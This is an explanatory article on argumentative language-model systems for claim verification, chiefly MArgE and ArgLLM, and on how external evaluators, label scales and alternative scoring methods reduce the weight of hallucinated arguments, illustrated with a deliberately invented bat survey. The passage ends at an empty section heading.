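# Scoring generated arguments with a stronger model to reduce the weight of hallucinated claims

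## What is being scored, and why by another model?

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a statement is true or false. Large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue the text they are given, can attempt this directly when a user asks whether a claim is true. In a small line of research, a language model instead writes short arguments for and against the claim. Each argument is given a numerical score for quality, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a verdict. This method is attractive because anyone can check afterwards which arguments produced the verdict and dispute them one at a time.

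The arguments are the weak point, because language models sometimes make false or invented claims in the same assured tone as everything else, a failure usually called hallucination. A *fabricated argument* is a generated argument that presents something false or invented as fact. One remedy is to have a second, stronger model rate the arguments, none of which it wrote, and to use its ratings to set how much each one counts.

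### A small argument tree

Suppose the claim is that bats are blind, and a language model has written three arguments around it:

- Root claim: Bats are blind.
  - Attack: Fruit bats have large eyes and find their food partly by sight.
  - Support: A 1974 survey of forty bat species found no working retina in any of them.
    - Attack: Researchers have recorded electrical responses to light in the retinas of living bats.

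The two attacks are true, but the survey never took place. It is a typical fabrication, with a year, a number of species and a definite finding.

The *root claim* is the statement at the top, whose truth the system has to decide. Each argument bears directly on one statement, its *parent claim*, which it supports if it counts in the claim's favour and attacks if it counts against it. The parent claim of the last argument is the survey, so the argument works only indirectly against the root claim that bats are blind, by undermining a supporter. The root claim and all the arguments beneath it form an *argument tree*, and the tree's *depth* is the number of layers of arguments, which is two here.

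Every statement in the tree has a *base score*, which rates it on its own, and a *final strength*, which also accounts for its supporters and attackers. Both are between 0 and 1. Most of these systems compute final strengths with DF-QuAD, a 2016 rule applied from the bottom of the tree upwards. The root claim's base score is usually set to 0.5, a *neutral prior*, so that the verdict depends only on the arguments.

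DF-QuAD uses only an argument's score and whether it supports or attacks, not its wording, so a fluent fabrication has as much effect as a true argument with the same score. In the bat tree without its last line, if the fruit-bat argument has a base score of 0.8 and the survey has 0.9, the root claim rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and the system's answer is that bats are blind. A score of 0.9 is plausible for the survey because it would settle the matter if it were true. Changing only the survey's score to 0.05 lowers the root claim to 0.125.

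The last line of the tree offers some defence, because an attack on the survey lowers the survey's final strength before the survey can affect the root claim. But that attack has to be generated too, most likely by the same model that made up the survey. Arguments in the bottom layer have nothing beneath them, so the base score is the only check on them.

### A model that scores its own arguments

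*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2025, introduced the argumentative LLM, or ArgLLM, from which these systems descend. The researchers wanted to explain a model's verdicts, so an ArgLLM calculates its verdict from the tree by arithmetic. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, produces text that looks like a justification, but nothing guarantees that the answer follows from it.

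An ArgLLM works in four steps:

1. A language model, the *generator*, writes one argument for the root claim and one against. For a tree of depth two, it then does the same for each of those arguments.
2. An *evaluator*, meaning whichever model scores the arguments, assigns the base scores. In every experiment that Freedman and colleagues ran, the evaluator was the generator itself, which gave its confidence in each argument as a percentage.
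3. DF-QuAD computes the final strengths.
4. The system returns "true" if the final strength of the root claim exceeds 0.5 and "false" otherwise.

The first step encourages fabrication because the generator has to look for an argument on each side, whether or not the claim is true. Freedman and colleagues let it decline when it finds no valid and convincing argument, but their prompt defines "valid and convincing" as a non-zero probability that the claim is true, which is a low bar. A model with no good evidence for a false claim can still produce a sentence that resembles evidence.

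One of their illustrations shows how lenient the second step can be. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, scored arguments about the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. It gave 0.85 to a supporting argument that the works were once controversial, and 0.70 to an attacking argument that opens by citing a lack of precise historical records, which is hardly an argument. The root claim's final score was 0.75, so it was judged "true". From a neutral prior, the two argument scores would have raised it only to 0.575, so 0.75 implies that Mixtral had also rated the claim itself, at about 0.7.

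A second example is closer to the problem of fabricated arguments. Mixtral wrote an attacking argument that contained a fallacy and gave it a base score of 0.9, and the system wrongly returned "false". When a user lowered the score to 0.5, the verdict changed to "true", the correct answer. The example shows, as Freedman and colleagues intended, that people can contest the system's decisions. It also shows that the generator gave a high score to its own flawed argument, and that the user corrected the score by hand, which an external evaluator is supposed to do automatically.

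### What MArgE changes

The ArgLLM design has separate roles for a generator and an evaluator, but Freedman and colleagues used the same model for both. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses different models. It is the central case for what follows because its evaluator is *external*, meaning that it wrote none of the arguments it scores.

Three models generate the arguments, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Mistral-7B from Mistral AI and Phi-3-Mini from Microsoft. All are small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and anyone can download them. Each builds its own tree without access to the others' trees. It writes up to three arguments about the root claim, and the number of arguments and the side each one takes are left to the model. In deeper trees it writes up to three more about each of those. Together, the three models can produce up to nine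 arguments with trees of depth one and thirty-six with trees of depth two.

Ng and colleagues limit each argument to one sentence of fewer than thirty words. They tell the generators, Llama and Phi, to include only arguments in which they are confident, and to avoid hedging and vague language. This presumably discourages some fabrication, but it also removes phrases such as "possibly" or "some sources suggest" that might have warned a reader, so any remaining fabrication looks like fact. Llama and Phi must also first decide whether the claim is likely to be true, then argue mostly for that side. A small model with a mistaken belief about bats will therefore tend to supply several arguments for the mistake. An ArgLLM, by contrast, prompts for one argument per side.

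Next, MArgE merges the trees into one. The simple method places all the arguments side by side under the same root claim. The alternative uses a small language model to convert sentences into lists of numbers, compares these lists, and merges arguments from different generators if their meanings are close enough. Merging deals only with repetition, so neither method removes false arguments.

After the merging, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scores the arguments. It reads each argument with its parent claim and chooses a graded label from a fixed list of verbal ratings, which the system converts into a base score. The root claim either keeps its neutral prior or is also rated by GPT-4o-mini. The system then applies DF-QuAD and the 0.5 threshold as before, except that Ng and colleagues describe a claim as true if its final strength is 0.5 or more, while Freedman and colleagues require more than 0.5.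 The difference matters only in an exact tie. If the fruit-bat argument and the invented survey had equal scores, the system's verdict on whether bats are blind would depend on which rule it used.

Ng and colleagues use an external model to score the arguments because, they argue, it adds more diverse sources of information and so reduces systematic bias. GPT-4o-mini was trained on different data and by a different process than the three generators, so it will know some things they don't. Systematic bias is error that repeatedly goes in the same direction, and self-scoring plausibly causes it, since whatever led a model to write that bats have no working retinas is still present when it rates that sentence. An external model may not share the mistake, but nothing in the design guarantees this.

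Neither reason concerns fabricated arguments. Ng and colleagues say elsewhere, in a passage on how easily people can understand and check the system's decisions, that external scoring has the further benefit of marking down hallucinations. They also describe GPT-4o-mini as the stronger model, but strength differs from independence. A weak external model would still bring in new information, and a strong model would still know more than Mistral-7B even if it scored its own arguments. MArgE changes both properties at once, and its experiments do not separate their effects.

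### The example in the paper

The opening figure of *MArgE* follows a true claim about college attendance in the United States through the system. Ng and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step and answer on its own. Its output included the country's higher percentage of young adults with degrees, but was uncertain about whether this meant that more Americans were enrolled. It concluded that the claim "lacks a definitive basis" and gave the answer "false".

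In the MArgE version, Llama, Mistral and Phi wrote the arguments, and GPT-4o-mini rated every argument and the root claim. Two arguments, L3 and M3 (from their labels, presumably the third arguments by Llama and Mistral), received a base score of 0.05, the lowest the evaluator could give. The root claim reached a final strength of 0.837, and the system correctly returned "true". Ng and colleagues cite L3 and M3 as examples of how external scoring marks down "obviously hallucinated arguments" and keeps them from strongly affecting the claim.

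This one illustration is the paper's direct evidence that fabricated arguments get low scores. The experiments measure how often the final verdict is right, not how many generated arguments were fabricated or how many of those GPT-4o-mini caught. An example chosen for the paper's first figure shows that this can happen, but not how often. The word "obviously" narrows the claim further, since the most damaging fabrications are those that aren't obvious.

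GPT-4o-mini had also rated the root claim, so the figure of 0.837 does not depend on the arguments alone. Ng and colleagues do not report what the root claim's final score would have been if L3 and M3 had kept higher scores, so it is unclear whether marking them down made any difference to this verdict.

### The test sets, and the age of the models

Both research groups test their systems on the same three sets of claims. Freedman and colleagues made them from existing question-and-answer datasets by having language models rewrite each question-answer pair as a statement that is either true or false, then checking and correcting the results by hand.

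- TruthfulClaim comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models that repeat common misconceptions.
- StrategyClaim comes from StrategyQA, whose questions require the model to work out and combine several steps of inference.
- MedClaim comes from MedQA, a set of questions from professional medical board examinations, and its claims come with background information that the system has to take as true.

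The main tests use 500 claims from each collection, half true and half false, so guessing would be right about half the time. In both systems, the generators and the evaluator rely on what they learned in training, without looking anything up. An evaluator can therefore recognise an invented survey only from what it already knows or from how implausible the survey sounds.

All four models in MArgE date from 2024, and GPT-4o-mini was a small, inexpensive model even then. It is "stronger" only relative to the generators, which are even smaller. These results may not hold for current models. A newer evaluator should know more, but a newer generator may also write fabrications that are harder to spot.

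Ng and colleagues posted *MArgE* as a preprint on 4 August 2025. In January 2026 its public record still showed only that version and no journal or conference reference, and a search turns up no published version since. The line of work has continued in related systems with different methods, rather than in later versions of MArgE. Imperial College London, where most of the researchers behind both systems work, lists among its 2026 publications ArgLLM-App, a web-based tool that lets users inspect an ArgLLM's arguments and contest its mistakes. *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2026) combines evidence from several models to predict future events and adds document retrieval, which MArgE lacks. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) uses an argumentation formula while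 training the models and allows "uncertain" as a third verdict.

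## How does the evaluator label an argument?

GPT-4o-mini, the evaluator in MArgE, rates each argument in a separate call. The prompt contains the argument and its parent claim, but nothing else from the tree. In the bat example, the prompt for rating the invented survey would include the claim that bats are blind, but not the argument about fruit bats or the attack on the survey. The prompt for rating that attack would include the survey, but not the root claim.

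Separate calls suit a base score, but they prevent the evaluator from detecting contradictions between arguments, which might reveal a fabrication. They also use more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), because every call repeats the same instructions. With two generators and trees of depth one, Ng and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini reads about 4,000 tokens for each root claim. At depth two, it reads 12,000 to 13,000. They estimate that rating several arguments in one prompt would cut this by about 70%, perhaps with a slight loss of accuracy.

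### The instructions and the labels

The prompt for an argument gives GPT-4o-mini the role of an expert reasoning assistant and takes it through five steps:

1. Read the claim and the argument.
2. Evaluate how directly the argument addresses the claim.
3. Consider whether the argument has a factual basis or rests on assumptions and anecdotes.
4. Look for ambiguity, generalisation or irrelevance that might weaken it.
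5. Choose one of seven "certainty labels" to show how persuasive the argument is, without explaining the choice.

The system then converts the label into a base score using a fixed table. When GPT-4o-mini also rates the root claim, it receives a different prompt with five "truthfulness labels".

| Base score | Label for an argument | Label for the root claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | certain | true |
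| 0.80 | almost certain | |
| 0.75 | | probably true |
| 0.65 | quite certain | |
| 0.50 | moderately certain | uncertain |
| 0.35 | slightly certain | |
| 0.25 | | probably false |
| 0.20 | almost uncertain | |
| 0.05 | uncertain | false |

GPT-4o-mini receives only the verbal labels. Ng and colleagues chose the number for each label, spacing the argument labels 0.15 apart. Neither scale reaches 0 or 1, so even the worst argument keeps a little weight.

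*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three common ways to turn expressions of confidence into comparable numbers. People can assign a value to each expression, researchers can learn the values from a small set of examples, or another model can interpret each expression in context. MArgE's table is closest to the first method, but Ng and colleagues report no evidence that people, or GPT-4o-mini, treat the seven labels as evenly spaced. Learning the values would require arguments of known quality, but the MArgE test sets record only whether each root claim is true.

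Some of the labels are also awkward English. "Quite certain" means "completely certain" to some people and "fairly certain" to others, and hardly anyone says "almost uncertain". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews earlier research and lists five expressions that people interpret consistently enough for a standard scale: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". MArgE uses none of them. The paper also cites evidence that a language model interprets such expressions roughly as people do, but that its existing beliefs about a statement distort the numbers it assigns to them. "Quite certain" may therefore represent different degrees of confidence in different arguments.

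### What "uncertain" means

The label "uncertain" has very different values on the two scales. If GPT-4o-mini can't determine whether a root claim is true, it should choose "uncertain", which gives the claim 0.50. "Uncertain" also seems the natural choice for an argument whose truth it can't determine, but the argument then gets 0.05, the same score as a root claim it judges false. The argument scale has no label for "false", so an argument that the evaluator can identify as invented and an argument on a subject it has no information about can both get the lowest score.

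A low score is a reasonable default for an argument of unknown quality. A root claim's base score works like a probability and is neutral at 0.5, but an argument's base score works like a weight and is neutral at 0, where the argument has no effect. If the root claim starts at 0.5, a single supporting argument with a score of 0.5 raises it to 0.75, which is a lot of influence for an argument the evaluator can't judge. With a score of 0.05, the same argument raises it only to 0.525. If the main concern is fabrication, it is safer to ignore whatever the evaluator doesn't recognise.

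The drawback is that true but obscure arguments also lose influence. An evaluator whose training data didn't include the recordings from bat retinas might give them the same 0.05 as the invented survey they refute. This is most likely in specialised subjects, where a general-purpose model has the largest knowledge gaps.

Ng and colleagues don't say whether they intended this effect, and their prompt does not define the labels. The evaluator could equally express ignorance with "moderately certain", which is in the middle of the list and worth 0.50. Ng and colleagues value verbal labels because people can interpret them, but someone who inspects the tree and sees "uncertain" next to an argument will probably not guess that the system has almost discarded it.

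### One label for several faults

The prompt mentions directness, factual basis and ambiguity, but the evaluator has to combine them into a single judgement of how persuasive the argument is. Persuasiveness is an odd thing to ask about when the concern is fabrication, because a good fabrication is persuasive. Here are three arguments about the claim that bats are blind, with labels that a well-informed evaluator might plausibly choose:

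| Argument | True? | Relevant? | Label | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit bats have large eyes and find their food partly by sight. | Yes | Yes | almost certain | 0.80 |
| Bats are the only mammals capable of powered flight. | Yes | No | uncertain | 0.05 |
| A 1974 survey of forty bat species found no working retina in any of them. | No | Yes | uncertain | 0.05 |

The argument about flight gets 0.05 because it has nothing to do with eyesight, and the survey gets 0.05 because it never took place. This is fine for the verdict, since neither should have much influence, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the scores to find fabrications. A score of 0.05 could mean that an argument is false, irrelevant, too vague or just unfamiliar, and the evaluator's output doesn't include a reason. The two arguments that scored 0.05 in the opening figure of *MArgE* may well be hallucinations,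 as Ng and colleagues say, but the scores alone don't show that GPT-4o-mini recognised them as such.

A combined label can also be too generous. The survey is false, but it addresses the claim directly and without ambiguity. An evaluator that treats falsehood as decisive will label it "uncertain". The prompt doesn't require this, though, and an evaluator that gives the three considerations equal weight might label the survey "quite certain", or 0.65, because it satisfies two of them. With no other arguments in the tree, the survey would then raise the root claim from 0.5 to 0.825 instead of 0.525.

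The instruction about factual basis may not help much either. It contrasts facts with assumptions and anecdotes, and the survey's precise details keep it from looking like an assumption or an anecdote. An evaluator that judged by appearance would rate the survey above the true argument about fruit bats, which cites no study.

### Supporting or attacking?

The evaluator's prompt, as printed in the paper, does not specify whether the argument supports or attacks the parent claim. This is usually obvious from the content, but the omission matters when a generator puts an argument on the wrong side. In MArgE, the generators start each argument with "Agree:" or "Disagree:", and a small model could easily pick the wrong word.

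Suppose Phi writes "Agree" in front of the argument about fruit bats, so the system counts it as support for the claim that bats are blind. The evaluator isn't shown the "Agree" label, and it may label the argument "certain" because the sentence is true and relevant. This argument alone would then raise the root claim from 0.5 to 0.975. If the evaluator were told that the system counts the argument as support, it could give it a low score because the sentence is evidence against the claim.

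The omission also makes the question about persuasiveness ambiguous. An evaluator might read it as "does this argument make the claim more believable?" and give low scores to good arguments against the claim. Both problems would disappear if the software kept "Agree:" or "Disagree:" when filling in the prompt, but the printed template shows only a slot for the argument.

### The ArgLLM prompt

Freedman and colleagues do specify the direction. They prompt the model for its confidence that the argument makes a compelling case "in favour of" or "against" the parent claim, whichever applies. They instruct it to consider both how well the argument supports or refutes that claim and whether the argument itself is correct, accurate and truthful. The model outputs a percentage from 0% (definitely invalid) to 100% (definitely valid). This score still combines truth and relevance, but the prompt mentions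 truth explicitly. They use a similar prompt, without a parent claim, for the root claim.

Freedman and colleagues encourage the model to be cautious and give moderate probabilities when it is unsure, so an unfamiliar argument should get around 0.5, compared with 0.05 for "uncertain" in MArgE. Moderate scores are sensible for estimating probabilities, but they leave a fabrication with considerable influence if the evaluator merely doubts it. ArgLLM offers some protection because it prompts for one argument on each side, and two doubtful arguments will roughly cancel out. Moderate scores for doubtful arguments would be more dangerous in MArgE, where a generator can put all its arguments on one side.

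Freedman and colleagues chose this prompt after testing three scoring prompts, each combined with three prompts for generating arguments. They ran Mistral and Mixtral on 200 claims from each of TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim. One of the rejected scoring prompts, written mostly by ChatGPT, asked for a certainty score from 0 to 1, with 0 defined as "maximum uncertainty", much like the bottom of MArgE's scale. It produced the least accurate verdicts with all three generation prompts. With a neutral prior, 57% to 59% of its verdicts were correct, compared with 59% to 62% for the chosen prompt. This is weak evidence against treating uncertainty as zero, because the ChatGPT prompt also left out the parent claim, so the model could not judge relevance.

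The other rejected prompt asked for a quality score from 0 to 100 based on factuality, relevance and effectiveness. With a neutral prior, its accuracy was 60% to 64%, higher than the chosen prompt's in two of the three combinations. The chosen prompt had the best single result, 67.5%, when the model also rated the root claim. Neither Freedman and colleagues nor Ng and colleagues compared verbal labels with percentages while keeping everything else the same.

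### Words, short scales or fine scales?

Other researchers have studied rating scales more directly, though mostly for different tasks, such as grading a model's answers or having a model report confidence in its own. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen numerical scales, changing only the scale. They converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100 and compared them with those from a 0–5 scale. On average, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Rounding to whole numbers on the 0–5 scale could explain a difference of at most 10 points.

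Scores were least stable on unusual ranges, such as 0.74 to 1.48, but the range from 0 to 1 was not especially stable either. Across the six main test sets, the counts that Kim and colleagues published add up to 15.6% of scores moving by more than 10 points when the scale ran from 0 to 1, compared with about 10% or 11% when it ran from 0 to 10, 50, 100 or 1,000. DF-QuAD needs numbers between 0 and 1, but this result suggests that it may be better to ask the evaluator for a score on another scale and convert it afterwards.

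Kim and colleagues also found larger shifts in tasks that rely on the grader's judgement (19.9% of scores) than in tasks with a checkable answer (11.8%). Rating an argument involves both. The evaluator has to decide whether the survey took place, which is a factual question it has no answer key for, and how persuasive the survey is, which is a matter of judgement. The seventeen graders in the study included GPT-4o-mini, and the larger and stronger models were generally less sensitive to the scale.

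A model may associate high numbers with quality regardless of the instructions, and verbal labels avoid this problem. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) proposes testing for it by changing "5 = Excellent" to "1 = Excellent", after which a reliable grader should give equivalent ratings. MArgE's evaluator sees no numbers, but it could still favour words like "certain" or the labels at the top of the list. Reversing the order of the labels would be an easy check.

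The evidence on how many steps a scale should have is mixed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked twelve graduate students and six language models to rate 150 items on three scales. The average human and average model ratings agreed best on the 0–5 scale (0.853, where 1 is perfect agreement), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805).

By contrast, Dai and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond 0–100* that a 0–5 scale worked worst. They asked seven models to answer questions and state their confidence, then measured how well the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A 0–20 scale was best for every model. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 0.95 on that scale, 0.92 on 0–100 and 0.84 on 0–5. A score of 1 would mean that the model's stated confidence captured all the information available from its answers.

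The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues allowed fractional ratings such as 3.7, while Dai and Wang required whole numbers, which left only six possible answers on the 0–5 scale. The studies also measured different things, since a model's ratings can agree with people's even if its confidence doesn't show when it is wrong. MArgE's seven labels allow no values in between, so they are closer to the six-step scale, which did badly. An evaluator might be able to make finer distinctions than seven labels can express, but Dai and Wang tested a model's confidence in its own answers, not its ratings of other models' arguments.

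For factual arguments, the scale may matter less than the evaluator's knowledge. Li and colleagues included 25 items from TruthfulQA, the source of TruthfulClaim, and agreement on these was much lower on every scale, between 0.404 and 0.565. Across the study, large disagreements between people and models typically depended on a few specific details, such as a single factual claim, in texts with little else to make up for a mistake. MArgE's one-sentence arguments will often be texts of this kind.

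### Bunched scores and unexplained labels

A fine scale is useful only if the model uses many of its values. Dai and Wang found that on the 0–100 scale, each model's three most common numbers made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

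Adding words to a numerical scale doesn't prevent answers from clustering in a few categories. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, offered models ten confidence categories, each pairing a phrase with a probability range, such as "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". On a set of trivia questions, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in two categories, centred on 85% and 95%.

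Ng and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o-mini chose each label. If it nearly always chose "certain" or "almost certain", few arguments would have lost much influence, whatever values the other five labels had. Relying on so few labels would also make exact ties more likely, and MArgE counts a tie as true.

The instruction not to explain the label may be a bigger weakness than the labels themselves. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with similar models that don't. The reasoning models' stated confidence was a better guide to their accuracy in 33 of 36 comparisons. The exact count may be off, because the main results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical on every measure, which looks like a copying error. Stated confidence was also a better guide for the reasoning models in other pairs.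 For example, GLM-4 and its reasoning counterpart, GLM-Z1, answered about the same share of trivia questions correctly (81.4% and 82.4%), but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.4 percentage points for GLM-4 and 2.9 for GLM-Z1.

The advantage remained when Yoon and colleagues asked for words alone or numbers alone. Explicit reasoning about confidence contributed little to it. The advantage came mainly from exploring alternatives and checking the answer, and ordinary models also improved when the prompt included examples of this kind of reasoning.

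GPT-4o-mini is not a reasoning model, and in MArgE it has to label an argument immediately, without first writing down what it knows about bats or whether such a survey is likely. The prompt for the root claim does tell it to think step by step, but in the tests with two generators and trees of depth one, it wrote only about 100 tokens in total for the root claim and up to six arguments. It therefore reasoned for a few sentences at most, and any reasoning was about the root claim rather than the arguments, which is where any fabrications were.

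## Would another way of scoring work better?

MArgE and the ArgLLM design both get their base scores by having a model read one argument and output a label or a percentage. Researchers have tried several other ways to produce the score, such as checking whether a model repeats itself, running contests between arguments, and training a scorer on the correctness of final verdicts. Their experiments mostly measure how often the verdict is right, not how often a fabricated argument gets a low score, so how each method would score a fabrication must largely be inferred from its design.

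### Measuring consistency instead of asking

A model's stated confidence may be a poor guide, so some researchers infer its confidence from its behaviour. If a model names the same capital for Australia ten times, it probably knows the answer, and if its answers vary, it is probably guessing. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares asking a model for its confidence with three methods based on this idea. Each of the three samples ten responses to the same prompt, then uses a separate model to judge whether one response implies or contradicts another.

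- *Semantic entropy* groups responses that imply each other, on the assumption that they mean the same thing, and adds up the probabilities of the responses in each group. Confidence is high if one group has nearly all the probability.
- *Eccentricity* treats the responses as points, which are closer together the more strongly the responses imply each other. Confidence is high if the points are, on average, close to their centre.
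- *LUQ* (long-text uncertainty quantification) weighs how strongly each pair of responses agree against how strongly they contradict each other, and averages the results. The original version splits responses into sentences, but Zhou and colleagues used a simpler one that keeps them whole.

They tested the methods inside ArgLLMs, with Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o-mini, on 500 claims from each of TruthfulClaim, StrategyClaim and MedClaim. The trees had a depth of one or two, and the root claim had either a neutral prior or a rating from the model. This gave 36 configurations for each method except semantic entropy, which had 24. Semantic entropy needs access to the model's internal probabilities, so they could not run it on GPT-4o-mini. In every configuration, the model scored its own arguments.

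| Method | Most accurate verdicts | Best Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct asking | 25 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| LUQ | 10 of 36 | 9 of 36 |
| Semantic entropy | 1 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| Eccentricity | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

The accuracy column adds up to 37 because of one tie. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the root claim's final strength and the truth (1 or 0), so it penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Direct asking does less well on this measure but still comes first, and its accuracy was never significantly below the best method's.

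Direct asking had its clearest lead with a neutral prior, where it was the most accurate method, or tied for first, in 16 of 18 configurations. With GPT-4o-mini and trees of depth one on TruthfulClaim, for example, direct asking got 74.8% of verdicts right, LUQ 61.0% and eccentricity 51.2%, hardly better than guessing. When GPT-4o-mini also rated the root claim, the figures rose to 81.6%, 78.0% and 72.2%, presumably because a good rating of the claim made up for poor scores on the arguments.

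Zhou and colleagues suggest that sampling does badly because arguments are long and contentious, which makes it harder to tell whether several of them have the same meaning. A simpler problem is that a request for an argument has many right answers, unlike a question about a country's capital. A well-informed model might argue that bats aren't blind by citing fruit bats' eyes in one sample and retinal recordings in the next. Neither argument implies the other, so semantic entropy and eccentricity would count this variety as uncertainty. LUQ should be less affected because it measures contradiction as well as agreement, and true arguments about different facts don't contradict each other. This may be why it came second.

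Another weakness is that the score depends on the ten samples, not on the particular sentence in the tree. If the samples all mention fruit bats, an invented sentence in the tree still gets a high score. An invented survey would more often get a low score, since its year and number of species would probably change from sample to sample. A false claim that the model has learned well enough to repeat across samples would get a high score.

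These methods are also a poor fit for an external evaluator. They measure how consistently a model produces a text, so they can't score a text that the model didn't write. This is why Zhou and colleagues could not use them on the root claims. In MArgE, they could run on the three generators, but each generator would then be scoring its own arguments again.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to sampling. Its raw results can fall outside the range 0 to 1, so Zhou and colleagues sorted them into 20 groups of equal size and spread the groups evenly over that range. This gives about half the arguments a score below 0.5, however good they are. The researchers acknowledge that the conversion probably hurt the sampling methods, and that they used small models and ran each configuration only once.

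### Contests between arguments

An evaluator might find it easier to compare two arguments than to rate one on its own. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge model the parent claim with one supporting and one attacking argument, and has it choose the stronger or declare a tie. The judge compares every supporting argument with every attacking argument for the same parent claim. Unlike MArgE's evaluator, it sees the invented survey next to the argument about fruit bats, and may notice that the two are hard to reconcile.

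The system converts the results into strengths with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for ranking competitors. If two arguments have strengths *a* and *b*, the first should win with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*). The strengths of all the arguments under one parent add up to 1. In the main version, the system averages each strength with a score the judge gave the argument on its own, then applies DF-QuAD.

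With one argument on each side and Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, contests produced more accurate verdicts than isolated scores in 14 of 15 combinations of generator and test set, with an average gain of about 4 percentage points. In trees of depth two, however, contests were less accurate in all 15 combinations. When Mixtral generated the arguments for TruthfulClaim, accuracy was 76.0% with isolated scores and 62.2% with contests. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that adding breadth to a tree helps more than adding depth, but they don't explain the drop.

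In a small tree with one argument per side and a neutral prior, the side that wins the contest practically always gets the verdict. The winner has a strength of 1 and the loser 0, and each is averaged with the argument's isolated score. An argument with an isolated score of 0.05 therefore ends up with 0.525 if it wins, while one with 0.8 ends up with 0.4 if it loses. The isolated scores matter only if the judge declares a tie.

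A fabricated argument therefore only needs to beat the opposing one. The survey wins if the judge believes it. It may also win, scoring at least 0.5, if the judge doubts it but the opposing argument is worse, such as the irrelevant one about powered flight. The prompt offers some protection by telling the judge to declare a tie if the arguments lack enough support.

Changing the evaluator raised accuracy more than adding contests did. Wadhwa and colleagues also had each of four smaller models score its own arguments in isolation. Replacing these self-scores with scores from Llama 3.3 70B raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 6.6 points. Adding contests raised the average by another 3.7 points. Neither change made the trees more accurate than the judge was without them. When Llama 3.3 70B directly answered whether each claim was true, it got 76.0% right on MedClaim, 81.0%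 on StrategyClaim and 81.6% on TruthfulClaim. When it generated the arguments and judged the contests, it got 69.0%, 75.8% and 79.4%.

### Splitting the score

MArgE's evaluator combines several considerations into one label, but it could instead rate relevance, evidence and logic separately, which would show users why an argument scored badly. Using the lowest of the three ratings as the overall score would be safer than averaging them, because one serious flaw would then be enough for a low score. An average, like a combined label, could still let the invented survey's relevance make up for its falsehood.

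*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts additional checks around the scores. Several "expert" models propose answers to a question and argue about them, while another model, the orchestrator, assigns the base scores. In the main tests, the experts and the orchestrator were all GPT-4o-mini, so the scorer had the same knowledge and blind spots as the models it was scoring.

One check removes arguments that are too similar to others, so that repetition doesn't inflate the result. This limits the effect of a misconception that several experts share, but an invented survey would pass easily because its details make it unlike the other arguments. In another, the orchestrator rates the proposed answers again without seeing the scores. If it disagrees with the calculated winner and is confident enough, the system looks for a single argument whose removal would make them agree. With DF-QuAD,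 this changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point on each of seven benchmarks.

ARGORA answered 88.2% of TruthfulQA questions correctly, compared with 82.6% for a single GPT-4o-mini given a similar prompt. On MedQA it got 81.6%, slightly less than the 82.2% from a majority vote of three direct answers. On six of the seven benchmarks, counting the supporting and attacking arguments corrected more answers than it made wrong, compared with choosing the answer with the highest base score. The arguments evidently improved on the orchestrator's base scores, but Jin and colleagues did not test whether setting those scores another way would have helped more.

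*ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false statements from statements there is no basis for judging, which MArgE's lowest label combines. It gives each statement a *veracity* score for how likely it is to be true and a *reliability* score for how well the evidence supports that judgement. The system searches for evidence in sources such as Wikipedia, fact-checking sites and social media. A language model records each document's stance and source, and a small neural network turns these records into the two scores. If reliability is below 0.7, the system splits the statement into two to four narrower ones and investigates those.

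If searches found no trace of the invented survey, it should get a low reliability score, and the system would then check details such as who conducted it. The real recordings from bat retinas should score highly on both measures once a search found the studies. To score well in ToE, the survey would have to appear in several documents, preferably from sources that look authoritative. That is harder than sounding plausible, though someone could plant such documents.

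Wang and colleagues tested this with 200 false claims. Half were rewritten in a more fluent and detailed style, and for the other half the researchers planted misleading passages among the material the system could retrieve. ToE correctly labelled 64% of the claims as false running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 and 54% running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The best competing methods reached 40% and 52% respectively. The figures are medians of ten trials, each using only 50 claims.

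Wang and colleagues never tested a version with a single score, and most of the competing methods didn't search for evidence, so this result doesn't show that two scores are better than one. Access to evidence probably explains much of the advantage. In a separate test on 30 claims, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 56.6% when the researchers removed Wikipedia and PolitiFact. The network also learned its scores from a language model's ratings, so the reliability score still reflects a model's judgment, although a person can look up the documents.

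### Training a scorer on verdicts

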